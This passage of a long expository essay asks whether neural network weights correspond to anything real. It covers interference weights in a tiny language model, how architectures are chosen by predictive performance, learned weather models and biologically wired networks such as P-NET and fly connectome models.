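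Agreement between seeds is a risky test of whether a weight describes something in the data. A more complicated toy model compresses 128 features into 16 numbers and is trained to learn a set of random connections between the features. The researchers had to choose its settings carefully because, under some settings, two runs arrived at the same arrangement of features, so even their interference weights would agree. Useful weights and interference weights also overlapped in size in this model, so discarding small weights would not separate the two. Olah and colleagues describe their results as very preliminary.

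### A weight for something that never happens

There is no list of correct connections to check a real language model against, so in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) judged virtual weights by their effect on predictions. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters on English text and computer code. Its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, and it represents each token in a text as a list of 256 numbers.

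The model calculates a score, called a logit, for each candidate next token and converts the scores into probabilities. Part of each score comes directly from the current token. The model stores one list of 256 numbers for each token as an input and another list of 256 for each token as a possible output. The dot product of an input token's list and an output token's list is the virtual weight between them, so about 2.1 million stored numbers determine 16.8 million direct connections.

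Other virtual weights pass through the attention or feed-forward blocks. The 1,024 feed-forward units tend to be polysemantic, so Turner and colleagues trained a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate the feed-forward block using 4,096 features, only some of which are active at a time. They added the transcoder's remaining error back to its output so that the expanded model's predictions matched the original's. Counting every connection between tokens, positions, features and logits gives about 331 million virtual weights, over a hundred times the number of parameters.

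The main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where the model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN". But the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Someone who read that weight as a fact about English would believe that "INutions" is a common sequence of letters.

The model still predicts "E" because each final score is the sum of contributions from several sources. The direct contribution of the token and its position is highest for "Mrs", the attention block's for "ely", and the feed-forward block's for "ATION", but all three give "E" a fairly high score, and it has the highest total. The other contributions also lower the score for "utions" so much that its large direct weight hardly matters. If someone could train the virtual weights individually, there would be no reason for this one to be large. In the actual model,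 changing the list for "IN" to reduce this weight would also alter thousands of other connections.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

To find such weights systematically, Turner and colleagues measured two properties. The effectiveness of a virtual weight is the size of its effect on the model's predicted probabilities, whether that effect is good or bad. For a direct weight $w$ to an output token with probability $p$, they estimate it as

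$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\,p(1-p)$$

averaged over the training text, with a value of zero wherever the input token is absent. A large weight can have very little effect if its target is nearly always implausible. For example, a weight of 3 to a token with a probability of 0.00001 contributes about 0.00005, while a weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.2 contributes 0.08. For weights that act through features or attention, the researchers calculate the resulting changes in all the logits and take half their variance, weighted by the predicted probabilities.

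The helpfulness of a weight is the average increase in the loss when one ablates it. A language model's loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, in units called nats. Ablating a direct weight $w$ changes the loss by

$$\ln\!\big(1 - p\,(1 - e^{-w})\big) + \begin{cases} w & \text{if the target token comes next} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

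With $w = 1$ and $p = 0.2$, ablation raises the loss by 0.865 when the target comes next and lowers it by 0.135 when another token does. If $p$ stays the same, the weight helps on average when the target follows more than 13.5% of the time. A positive weight to a token that never follows, such as the weight from "IN" to "utions", can only raise the loss.

The "utions" weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues ranked the weights by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E" second, and the other leading tokens were also plausible endings in capital letters. Ranking by size works poorly here partly because the sizes differ little. The median weight from "IN" is about a third as large as the largest, whereas the median effectiveness is about a ten-thousandth of the maximum.

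Some large weights are helpful. For example, a feature that responds to Chinese text has its largest weights to pieces of Chinese characters and to the Chinese full stop. But a feature for word endings in European languages, especially French, has its largest weights to tokens in Arabic script. Ranking the weights by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down, although some harmful weights remain near the top.

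Another feature responds mainly to line breaks in computer code. It gets its signal from attention to surrounding code, and strong negative weights from other kinds of blank space stop it from responding to those. These negative weights are among the most effective. The feature's largest positive incoming weights are from positions in the text, but it does not track how far the text has advanced, because the positions also act through attention and the two effects nearly cancel.

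Across the whole model, nearly all of the most effective weights were helpful. Within each type of connection, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one in the researchers' sample. Training pushes strongly against a harmful weight with large effects and only weakly against one whose effects barely reach the output. At moderate effectiveness, helpful and harmful weights were mixed, so effectiveness alone could not separate them.

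### How many weights remain

If most virtual weights were interference, removing them might leave a model small enough to read. Turner and colleagues removed the least effective weights first and measured the loss on text outside the training data. The full model had a loss of 3.38 nats.

| Share of virtual weights removed | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

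An increase of 0.011 nats raises the model's perplexity by only about 1%. But 30% of its 331 million weights is still about 99 million. Keeping just 1% of the weights made the model's predictions much worse.

Using helpfulness instead would probably not give a much smaller model. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% were helpful on average. Some of those averages could be due to chance, but even the statistically clear cases amount to tens of millions of weights in the whole model. The benefit is concentrated, so keeping about 2.4% of the weights would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness in the sample. In the whole model, 2.4% is still about eight million weights, nearly three times the original model's parameter count. The estimate ignores interactions between the removed weights.

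Neither the original parameters nor the virtual weights each have a counterpart in the phenomena the model predicts. The original parameters are comparatively few, but each contributes to thousands of connections. Editing a single one can't remove the connection from "IN" to "utions", for example. The virtual weights separate those connections, but many are useless or harmful, and there are too many helpful ones for anyone to read.

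The model is tiny, and its loss was still falling when training stopped, so longer training might have weakened some of the interference. Turner and colleagues also suspect that a better choice of units would make the description sparser. Several of their transcoder's features are polysemantic, and the attention heads probably are too. Individual tokens may also be the wrong units. Suppose any of 1,000 tokens that end a word can precede any of 1,000 tokens that begin one. Describing this token by token takes a million connections, but adding one intermediate feature for "a word has just ended" reduces that to 2,000. Nobody yet knows whether such a description exists for the whole model. Other researchers look for simpler parts by training networks with few non-zero weights or by decomposing the parameters themselves.

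### Whether networks consist of such features

A better set of units can exist only if the network's computation divides into features. It does in the toy models, because the researchers supplied the features. Researchers have not agreed on a definition of a feature for real networks. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and mostly meant properties that a sufficiently large network would devote a unit to.

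Some of what a network can do may not correspond to any stored feature. In the early 1980s the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished explicit representations, such as a rule written in a computer's memory, from tacit ones, which exist only in how a system behaves. A chess program may reliably protect its king because it searches many moves ahead, even if a complete list of its features would not include the advice to protect the king.

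Methods for extracting features can also appear to find features that training did not put there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several popular methods produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. It compares this to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans showed a dead salmon apparently responding to photographs of people. A meaningful-looking feature is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned it, unless the same method finds no such feature in suitable comparison networks. This problem affects the "utions" result less because that connection runs between tokens, which nobody had to extract.

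A different objection is that individual units are clearer than researchers believed. Cammarata, who helped find the original evidence for superposition in InceptionV1, now considers superposition the wrong explanation for that network. People could interpret almost none of the units in its last layer. With an architecture meant to help deep layers learn, but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the units in that layer were easy to interpret. In the language model Qwen3-32B, a preliminary audit found one main role in about 90% of cases, counting a unit's positive and negative activations separately. Many responses that seemed unrelated had a common origin. For example, one unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and notes that the percentage depends on how one counts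 weak activations and related meanings.

Several studies from 2026 support part of this view. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary feed-forward units describe a model as sparsely as the features that researchers extract with a second network. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what units add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One unit in a Llama model is active both for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but the unit makes the token "John" more likely in both cases. A unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled.

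Clear units do not necessarily make a model easy to read. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ablated the weakest 92.2% of unit activations in the specialised subnetworks of a Qwen model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. They acknowledge that some units are genuinely polysemantic. inneratom-ai (2026) replied with *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which applied the same limit on the loss to 23 models. The largest Gemma 3 model needed a smaller share of its units for each token than the smallest, 21.5% compared with 37.9%. But because it has many more units, it needed about 286,000 of them, compared with about 14,000 for the smallest.

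Even a unit with one clear role has thousands of incoming weights, and the role does not explain each of them. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim could describe very few individual weights in dense models. Giving every unit a clear role would also not remove the interference between "IN" and "utions", which arises before any feed-forward unit is involved. The model represents each of its 4,096 tokens as a list of only 256 numbers, so the lists cannot all be at right angles to one another.

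## Why architectures are chosen for predictive performance

The use of 256 numbers per token is a design choice rather than a fact about English. Before training, designers choose the length of such lists, the number of layers, the type of each layer and the activation function. Together these choices make up a network's architecture, which determines which weights exist. Designers mostly train several candidate architectures and keep the one that predicts best for the amount of computation it needs. If they copied the architecture from the phenomenon instead, the weights might have counterparts in it.

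### Choosing by trial

To compare architectures fairly, designers train each one on the same data and measure its error on held-out data. Training a large model is expensive, so they usually compare small versions and then train the best one at full size.

A network with more layers must have narrower ones to keep the same number of parameters. *Falcon Perception* (2026), which describes a model that finds objects in pictures from a written description, compares five shapes with about 300 million parameters each. The best had 42 layers and a width of 512 numbers, and scored 54.0 at deciding whether the described object was present. One with 20 layers and a width of 768 scored 53.2 and could be the better choice where speed matters. A network with 54 layers scored only 50.0, less than one with 72 layers, and the only explanation the paper offers is that 54 layers and that width happen to combine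 badly.

Designers also choose activation functions for predictive performance. *Training nGPT* (Loshchilov and Ginsburg, 2026) compared the squared ReLU, which squares the output of an ordinary ReLU, with SwiGLU, which multiplies two weighted sums after applying a nonlinear function to one of them. SwiGLU's held-out loss was 0.4% to 0.9% lower at all six model sizes. It ran up to 5% slower, but Loshchilov and Ginsburg estimate that its better predictions give a net saving of 15% to 20% in training, and they recommend it for that reason.

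Nobody is sure why the activation function SwiGLU works. Noam Shazeer, who introduced it in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) tested many activation functions in the same transformer. Functions that use multiplication as SwiGLU does reached lower final losses (1.807 to 1.834) than the standard model (1.865), while two others did clearly worse than the standard. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the reasons as poorly understood, and looks for them in how the function affects training rather than in anything about language.

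The choice between types of layer illustrates the whole procedure. Attention layers take more memory as the text grows, because each token can draw on all earlier ones. A recurrent layer keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it with every token. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) compared attention, two recurrent designs (Gated DeltaNet and Mamba2) and mixtures in *Olmo Hybrid*, a technical report on an open-weight language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They trained each candidate at seven sizes on identical data. The scores below are the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of the correct answers on tests in mathematics, code and question answering, so lower is better.

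| Layers | Share of attention layers | 60 million parameters | 600 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 100% | 1.155 | 0.781 | 0.682 |
| Gated DeltaNet only | 0% | 1.080 | 0.761 | 0.677 |
| Mamba2 only | 0% | 1.146 | 0.787 | 0.718 |
| Gated DeltaNet and attention | 50% | 1.093 | 0.787 | 0.674 |
| Gated DeltaNet and attention (chosen) | 25% | 1.077 | 0.754 | 0.669 |
| Gated DeltaNet and attention | 12.5% | 1.082 | 0.748 | 0.675 |
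| Mamba2 and attention | 25% | 1.130 | 0.772 | 0.698 |

Merrill and colleagues chose three recurrent layers for each attention layer because that ratio performed best or nearly best at the larger model sizes. The margins are small, and candidates of the same nominal size differ somewhat in their actual number of parameters. Gated DeltaNet layers need extra parameters, so the designers cut the number of heads per layer from 32 to 30 to match the size and speed of their previous model. Neither the ratio nor the number of heads is meant to describe language.

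Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) estimates how much of such a comparison is noise. The company, which builds models that write software, trained the same baseline five times and found that its average score had a standard deviation of about 0.0026, so it ignored differences below 0.005. On short texts, the attention design it adopted scored 0.5455 and the most resource-intensive design scored 0.5389. Poolside uses AI agents to design, run and analyse these comparisons.

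### What the loss can detect

Held-out error, such as mean squared error, depends on an architecture's predictions but not on the layers that produced them. A designer choosing by held-out error would have no reason to prefer either of the two XOR networks described earlier, one based on the difference of its inputs and the other on their sum, even if the real system worked by adding. A mistaken dependency raises the error only if it leads to wrong predictions on the held-out cases.

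Such ties are common because networks are so flexible. In 1989 Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved a version of what mathematicians call the universal approximation theorem. Take any continuous function $g$ on a closed and bounded set $K$ of inputs, and any tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$. There is then a network with one hidden layer of some number $n$ of units such that

$$\Big|\,g(x)-\sum_{j=1}^{n}v_j\,f(w_j\cdot x+b_j)\Big|<\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } x \text{ in } K$$

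Their proof covered S-shaped activation functions, and later proofs extended the result to every continuous activation function that is not a polynomial, including the ReLU.

The ball that rolls $t^2$ metres in $t$ seconds illustrates the theorem. With $n$ evenly spaced ReLU units, a network can match the ball's position during the first two seconds to within $1/n^2$ metres, so 32 units reduce the error to about a millimetre. With other weights, the same formula would fit a tide or a cooling cup of coffee equally well. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the form of the network resembles the system. The same is true of a good fit by a long polynomial, because polynomials can also approximate any continuous function on such a set.

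The theorem guarantees nothing outside $K$. After three seconds the ball has rolled 9 metres, but the network with 32 units predicts 7.94 because its last straight piece continues. Adding units only moves this prediction towards 8. The theorem also doesn't limit how many units a function may need or guarantee that training will find the right weights. *The physics of representation* (Poldrack, 2020) notes that a network may be able to approximate a function and still not learn it in a reasonable time. So designers have to choose among architectures, although one hidden layer would be enough in principle.

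### Explaining and predicting

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman described two cultures of data analysis. Members of the data-modelling culture assume a form for the process that produced the data, such as a straight line plus noise, then estimate its parameters and draw conclusions from them. Those in the algorithmic culture treat the process as unknown and look for any function that predicts its outcomes well. Breiman favoured the algorithmic culture and warned that scientists who insist on simple forms may draw wrong conclusions about complex phenomena. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, he showed with a medical example that one can sometimes learn more about a phenomenon by analysing a good predictor than by reading the parameters of a simple model.

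The statistician Galit Shmueli distinguished in 2010 between explaining and predicting, two aims that can require different models even for the same data. Freiesleben and colleagues think this separates the aims too sharply, since a model that predicts well can also help scientists explain. Still, the best predictor can differ from the true model, as a very small example shows.

Suppose that students' test scores, counted from the average, follow the equation

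$$y = 2x_1 + 0.5x_2 + \text{noise}$$

where $x_1$ is 1 for students with a tutor and −1 for the others, $x_2$ is 1 for students who eat breakfast and −1 for the others, and the noise has a variance of 9. A researcher has data on $n$ students, divided equally among the four combinations. The expected squared error of a fitted model on a new student is

$$\text{noise variance} + \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

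Bias is the error that would remain after averaging over many samples of students, and variance measures how much the prediction changes from one sample to the next. Each coefficient the researcher estimates adds $9/n$ to the variance. Leaving out breakfast avoids one $9/n$ term but adds a squared bias of $0.5^2 = 0.25$.

| Students in the sample | Expected error with tutoring and breakfast | Expected error with tutoring only |
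|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.90 | 9.70 |
| 36 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| 100 | 9.18 | 9.34 |

With fewer than 36 students, the model that omits a real influence predicts better on average than the model with the correct form. Someone whose only aim is prediction should therefore choose the wrong model.

More data removes the advantage in this example, but it doesn't lead to the true form in general, because a large network with enough data can also approximate the correct equation and predict almost as well. The number of parameters alone also isn't enough to tell how much a network's predictions will vary. The grades network had far more parameters than the regressions but predicted better.

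### Two ways to forecast the weather

Weather forecasting allows an unusually direct comparison of physics-based and learned models because the same institutions now run both. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) describes a project, supported by the World Meteorological Organization, that collects forecasts from physics-based, learned and hybrid models at 11 institutions. The table compares the two models from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

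| Part | Physics-based model | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the atmosphere | Quantities such as wind and temperature at 137 heights, on a grid with points about 9 km apart | Quantities of the same kind at 13 heights, on a grid with points about 28 km apart |
| Rule for the next state | Equations for the motion of air, plus simplified formulas for processes such as cloud formation | A graph neural network, which passes signals between linked points, combined with a transformer |
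| Fitted numbers | Tuned parameters in the simplified formulas | Weights trained to reduce the squared error on past weather |
| Length of one step | 450 seconds | 6 hours |

The inputs and outputs stand for the same things in both models, but the rules connecting them differ. To find out how storms would move if the Earth turned faster, a meteorologist can increase the rotation rate in the physics-based model and run it again. The learned model has no number for the rotation rate, although the weather it learned from depends on that rate.

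Some parts of the physics-based models also lack a counterpart in the atmosphere. One institution divides the globe into a grid based on a cube, another uses an icosahedron, and others use latitude and longitude, all for the sake of computation. The model at Brazil's CPTEC/INPE apparently damps air movements too strongly, a side effect of its numerical methods.

McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues compared ten-day forecasts for 2024, a year that was not in the learned models' training data. Some of these models were based directly on GraphCast, a graph network that Google DeepMind published in 2023. Their errors for temperature at a height of about 5.5 km were similar to those of ECMWF's physics-based model, usually the most accurate of its kind. ECMWF's own learned model, which has a modified architecture, had smaller errors. Most of the institutions with learned models use graph networks, whereas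 their physics-based models are much more varied.

Beyond the seventh day, the China Meteorological Administration's learned model had the smallest errors because it smoothed away whatever it could not predict. Suppose a shower will drop 10 mm of rain on one of two neighbouring towns, with equal probability. A forecast that picks one town has a total squared error of 0 if it is right and $10^2 + 10^2 = 200$ if it is wrong, or 100 on average. A forecast of 5 mm for each town always has an error of $5^2 + 5^2 = 50$. Training on squared error therefore favours the second forecast, even though it describes an outcome that cannot happen.

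All the learned models had too little energy in wind patterns smaller than about 2,000 km. In the Chinese model, the deficit began at about 8,000 km. The German weather service trained its learned model only on single steps of three hours, which kept more of the small-scale detail but made its errors grow faster. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues also mention learned forecasts of negative rainfall, which a network can produce if nothing in its architecture rules them out. Hybrid models, which steer a physics-based model towards the large-scale pattern of a learned forecast, recover most of the missing detail but make slightly larger errors.

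Whether a learned or a physics-based model is better depends on the measure of performance and on the time and energy available. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compares ECMWF's learned and physics-based ensembles, sets of forecasts that together indicate how uncertain the weather is. Before statistical correction, the physics-based ensemble was substantially better at every forecast length. Correcting both ensembles for their typical errors narrowed the gap, and most of the differences that remained significant were at short range. But the learned model produces forecasts ten times faster, with about a thousandth of the energy. ECMWF has run it alongside the physics-based model since July 2025.

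### Mendel's genes and unit 123

Forecasters can use a good predictor without claiming that the atmosphere contains layers of units. Psychologists who use connectionist models, which represent the mind as a network of simple connected units, need more than good predictions because they want the network to be a theory of thinking. Green argues in *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?* that most of these networks are not theories of cognition.

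Green compares network units with Gregor Mendel's genes. Mendel could not observe genes, but each one in his theory was responsible for a particular trait, which was part of the reason for assuming that it existed. Rules in older computer models of language have the same kind of justification. A linguist can justify a rule for attaching nouns by pointing out that the model would produce ungrammatical sentences without it. By contrast, there is probably no particular reason for a network to contain unit 123, and the network would probably work as well without it.

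In another of Green's examples, a historian trains a network to predict which uprisings turn into revolutions, from variables such as the state of the economy and public morale. The network has 72 units between its inputs and outputs, and its predictions are excellent. This does not show that revolutions involve 72 corresponding factors. Green concludes that such a simulation adds little to knowledge unless someone can interpret what happens inside it.

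A connectionist might reply that only the general type of architecture is being tested, not the exact number of units. Green considers this claim too vague to be worth much, because hardly any result could refute it. A more ambitious reply is that early physicists also explained visible matter by millions of unobserved atoms. Green answers that atoms are small pieces of the matter they explain, so physicists knew where to look for them, but nobody knows where in a thought to look for a unit.

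Genetics has moved beyond Mendel's simple scheme. Most traits depend on many genes, and a single gene often affects several traits, so a theory can reasonably include an entity that has no single effect of its own. This weakens Green's demand for a specific role, but biologists can also find a gene on a chromosome and read its sequence even without knowing what it does. Some units in trained networks do have clear roles, as the work on image classifiers and language models showed, but researchers discover those roles after training, and the designer did not have them in mind when choosing the number of units.

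Green allows that units could stand for neurons. The objection at the time was that a typical unit excites some units and inhibits others, which few neurons in mammals do. Later research gave the idea more support. Poldrack describes work in which Daniel Yamins and James DiCarlo trained many image-recognition networks with different architectures, selected the most accurate, and compared it with recordings from monkeys that saw the same pictures. The network's early layers best predicted activity in early visual areas, and its later layers best predicted activity in later areas, although the network was not trained on brain data. But Yamins and DiCarlo predicted activity in each brain region from a weighted combination of many units, and had to fit the weights to the recordings. The result connects layers with brain regions, but it does not match an individual unit, such as unit 123, with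 a neuron.

### Whether successful architectures mirror the world

Poldrack uses the same work to argue that selection by performance does lead to architectures that match reality. One example is a 1,542,984-pixel greyscale photograph of a cat. Each pixel can have 256 levels of brightness, so there are $256^{1{,}542{,}984}$ possible pictures of that size, too many for any system to learn the right label for each separately. Yet networks with only tens of millions of parameters recognise new photographs of cats. Poldrack concludes that their architectures must have an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some functions over others, that fits the way the world produces images.

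The explanation draws on a 2017 paper by Lin and colleagues. The physical processes behind real images are mostly local, follow the same laws in different places, and build large structures out of smaller ones. A network with many layers of simple local operations can use these properties, so the number of parameters it needs grows in proportion to the number of relevant dimensions instead of exponentially.

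Convolution is the clearest case. A convolutional layer applies the same few weights at every position of a picture. For a single row of pixels and a kernel of two weights, unit $i$ computes

$$z_i = w_1 x_i + w_2 x_{i+1}$$

with the same $w_1$ and $w_2$ for every $i$. With weights of −1 and 1, the row 0, 0, 5, 5, 0, 0 gives 0, 5, 0, −5, 0, which marks the two edges of the bright patch. Moving the patch one pixel to the right gives 0, 0, 5, 0, −5, the same response one place further along. A dense layer with one unit per pixel of the cat photograph would need about 2.4 trillion weights. A convolutional layer with a kernel of three by three pixels needs nine.

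A convolutional network's two restrictions correspond to facts about pictures. Each unit takes input from only a small patch, because nearby pixels usually belong to the same object, and all units share their weights, because a cat looks much the same on the left of a picture as on the right. If the pixels of every picture were shuffled in the same fixed way, the network would lose its advantage over a dense network, because neighbouring pixels would no longer show neighbouring parts of the scene. The dense network could learn the shuffled pictures as well as the originals, since it would only need its first-layer weights in a different order.

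Poldrack is right that an architecture can reflect facts about the world, but those facts hold for cats, X-rays and satellite images alike. Freiesleben and colleagues similarly tie the inductive biases behind architectural choices to a domain of data. Convolution restricts the weights in a general way, and training on a particular set of pictures has to determine their values. Similarly, knowing that the laws of physics are the same everywhere does not tell us whether gravity weakens with the square or the cube of the distance.

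Architectures other than convolution also work for images. The main network of *Falcon Perception* is a transformer that processes patches of a picture and words together. Transformers also handle computer code and form part of ECMWF's learned weather model, so any structure the architecture shares with the world must be common to pictures, programs and the weather.

For language, Merrill and colleagues propose a more specific match. They prove that networks mixing attention with Gated DeltaNet can perform certain tasks related to running computer code that neither type of layer can perform alone. They also argue, using a simplified mathematical model of learning, that a network that can represent such tasks exactly has more capacity left for everything else. Gated DeltaNet's advantage over the less expressive Mamba2 fits this explanation. But a restricted version of Gated DeltaNet, which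 should in theory be less capable, did about as well as the full one, scoring 0.667 against 0.669 at a billion parameters. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that this may conflict with their theory. Even if they are right, the architecture matches only a broad class of computations. Designers who want a network to reflect one particular system have to build in what they already know about it.

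## Networks wired to copy the structure of a known system

Some designers copy the known structure of a system into the network. Each unit represents a gene, a part of a cell or a neuron, and a weight links two units only where the real system has a connection. Each weight therefore stands for a real connection even before training. But training sets the weight's value only to reduce prediction error, so the value describes that connection only if the data rule out other values that would give equally good predictions.

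Suppose neuron A sends signals to B, and B sends signals to C. B multiplies its input by a gain $g_B$, and C multiplies its input by a gain $g_C$, so the activity of C is $g_B\,g_C$ times that of A. If an experimenter records only A and C and finds a ratio of 6, the gains could be 2 and 3, or 1 and 6. The experimenter can rule out a direct connection from A to C by knowing the wiring, but can't tell which pair of gains is correct without also recording B.

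### Units named after genes and pathways

DCell, a neural network from 2018, predicts how fast yeast cells grow when some of their genes are missing. Biologists sort the parts of a cell into a hierarchy, in which small groups of proteins belong to larger structures and processes. In *Using deep learning to model the hierarchical structure and function of a cell*, Ma, Yu and colleagues gave each of 2,526 such subsystems its own group of units. According to the Ideker Lab, which developed the network, units take input only from the subsystems one level below. After training on several million genotypes, DCell predicted growth nearly as accurately as laboratory observations.

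The names apply to groups of units. Reordering the units within a group doesn't change the function the network computes, so a single weight there has no clearer counterpart than a weight in a dense network.

P-NET gives each gene and each pathway a unit of its own. A pathway is a set of genes whose products work together on some task, such as controlling when a cell divides. Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery*, built P-NET to distinguish advanced, treatment-resistant prostate cancers from primary ones, using the mutations and the extra or missing gene copies in each tumour. The wiring comes from a catalogue of 3,007 pathways. One can write a layer as

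$$a = f\big((M \odot W)\,x + b\big)$$

where $M$ is a table of ones and zeros and $\odot$ multiplies two tables entry by entry. An entry of $M$ is 1 if the gene belongs to the pathway, or the smaller pathway to the larger one, and otherwise 0. Training can therefore never create a connection that the catalogue lacks.

The data came from 1,013 tumours, 333 of them advanced. On test tumours, P-NET reached an AUC of 0.93, meaning it gave a randomly chosen advanced tumour a higher score than a randomly chosen primary one 93% of the time. A dense network with the same number of parameters did worse on average at every training-set size, and the difference was statistically significant for training sets of up to 500 tumours. In two further groups of patients, P-NET correctly classified 73% of primary tumours and 80% of metastatic ones.

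Elmarakeby and colleagues then used DeepLIFT to score the importance of each unit. This method divides a change in the output among the units that contributed to it. The top genes included *AR* and *TP53*, which researchers had long linked to advanced prostate cancer, and *MDM4*, whose role was less clear. Because each of these units represented a specific gene, the team could follow up on the *MDM4* score with an experiment. When they disabled the gene in prostate cancer cells, the cells multiplied more slowly.

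The scores themselves are less reliable. Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, trained P-NET 50 more times with different random seeds. The copies were about as accurate as the original and gave many units similar scores, but a significant number of scores changed. In each of the last two layers, the unit that ranked first in the published network ranked second in the copies. For DTox, another network with biological wiring, the correlation between the scores of two copies ranged from 0.98 to −0.98. When several genes carry the same information, the random starting weights determine which ones a copy uses. Collinear variables leave the coefficients of a regression undetermined for the same reason.

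Unequal wiring also biases the scores. Esser-Skala and Fortelny trained P-NET on artificial data in which every input predicted the diagnosis perfectly, so all genes were equally informative. Some units still consistently scored higher than others. In another test they shuffled the diagnoses, leaving nothing real to learn, and the scores still had a correlation of 0.48 with the original ones. In both cases, units that can receive information from many others tended to score highly.

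Esser-Skala and Fortelny corrected for this by comparing each score with the one from shuffled data. *AR* and *MDM4* still stood out, but *TP53* scored lower than expected from the wiring alone. *TP53* is still an established cancer gene, so this means only that its high score in P-NET was poor evidence of its importance. Such checks were rare. Among 25 networks of this kind, Esser-Skala and Fortelny found one whose developers had trained it repeatedly and one whose developers had compared its interpretations with those from shuffled labels.

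Networks with incorrect wiring can predict just as well. In *Sparsity is All You Need*, Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025) replaced the pathways in 15 published networks with random associations, keeping the same share of connections. None of the networks predicted worse, and three predicted better. The 100 most important inputs to DeepKEGG, one of those three, included 21 known to be related to tumours when it used the real pathways and 20 when it used random ones.

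Both versions keep the correct names for their inputs, so a network can find informative genes without correct pathways. The hidden units of a randomised network correspond to no pathway, yet its predictions are no worse, so accuracy can't show that a hidden unit in the original tracks the pathway it is named after. Caranzano and colleagues suggest that such units may combine several unrelated signals, as in superposition.

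### The wiring of a fly's visual system

For parts of the fruit fly's brain, biologists know the wiring neuron by neuron. They trace the neurons through electron microscope images and count the synapses, the contacts through which one neuron influences another. The resulting map is called a connectome. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, used one to build a network of 45,669 neurons and 1,513,231 connections from the pathways that detect motion. The weight from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ is

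$$w_{ij} = \sigma\,\alpha\,N_{ij}$$

where $N_{ij}$ is the number of synapses, $\sigma$ is +1 if they excite the receiving neuron and −1 if they inhibit it, and $\alpha$ is the strength of a single synapse.

| Quantity | Where its value comes from |
|---|---|
| Number of synapses $N_{ij}$ | Electron microscopy |
| Sign $\sigma$ | The chemical messengers and receptors of each cell type |
| Strength $\alpha$, one for each connected pair of cell types | Training |
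| Response speed and resting voltage of each of the 64 cell types | Training |

Neurons of the same type share their values, so training had to set only 734 numbers. Without the connectome, it would have had to set more than a million.

Lappalainen and colleagues trained the network to estimate how each part of the picture was moving in clips from an animated film, without using any recordings of neurons. They trained 50 networks this way and compared them with recordings of real neurons from 26 earlier studies. Flies process brightening and darkening in separate channels, and the networks' median prediction put all 32 cell types whose channel is known in the correct one. The networks also correctly identified the cell types T4 and T5 as motion detectors, though the best group of networks mispredicted the response of another type, Tm4.

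Networks with the same wiring but random values for the 734 parameters also predicted the channels accurately. However, they predicted the motion detectors' preferred directions poorly. The wiring and the signs were therefore enough to predict the channels, but accurate predictions of the directions also depended on the fitted values.

Those values were not unique, because the 50 training runs arrived at different parameters. In real flies the cell type T4c responds to upward motion. The trained networks fell into three groups:

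| Prediction for T4c | Average error on the motion task |
|---|---|
| Prefers upward motion (correct) | 5.297 |
| Prefers downward motion | 5.316 |
| No preferred direction | 5.357 |

The errors of the first two groups differ by less than 0.4%, so the task barely distinguishes a correct mechanism from a reversed one. In the reversed networks, two types of neuron that feed into T4c had swapped their responses to light and dark. A single recording from T4c is enough to exclude the wrong groups, which also settles how the two input types respond. All the comparisons were between neural responses, so they support the fitted synapse strengths only indirectly.

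Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, used pairs of simulated networks to study the general problem. The teacher network represents the brain. The student network has the same wiring but not the same properties of individual neurons, such as their gains. In a longer paper, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, they report that the wiring and the task together often do not determine the student's activity. When they also trained the student to match recordings from a few of the teacher's neurons, it predicted the activity of the others well above chance. The number of recordings needed depended on how many independent patterns the activity contained, not on the number of neurons.

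Student networks that were trained on recordings but lacked the connectome could not predict the activity of unrecorded neurons. Kim, Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Connectivity Distributions from Neural Dynamics Using Flows*, likewise note that different wirings can produce identical activity.

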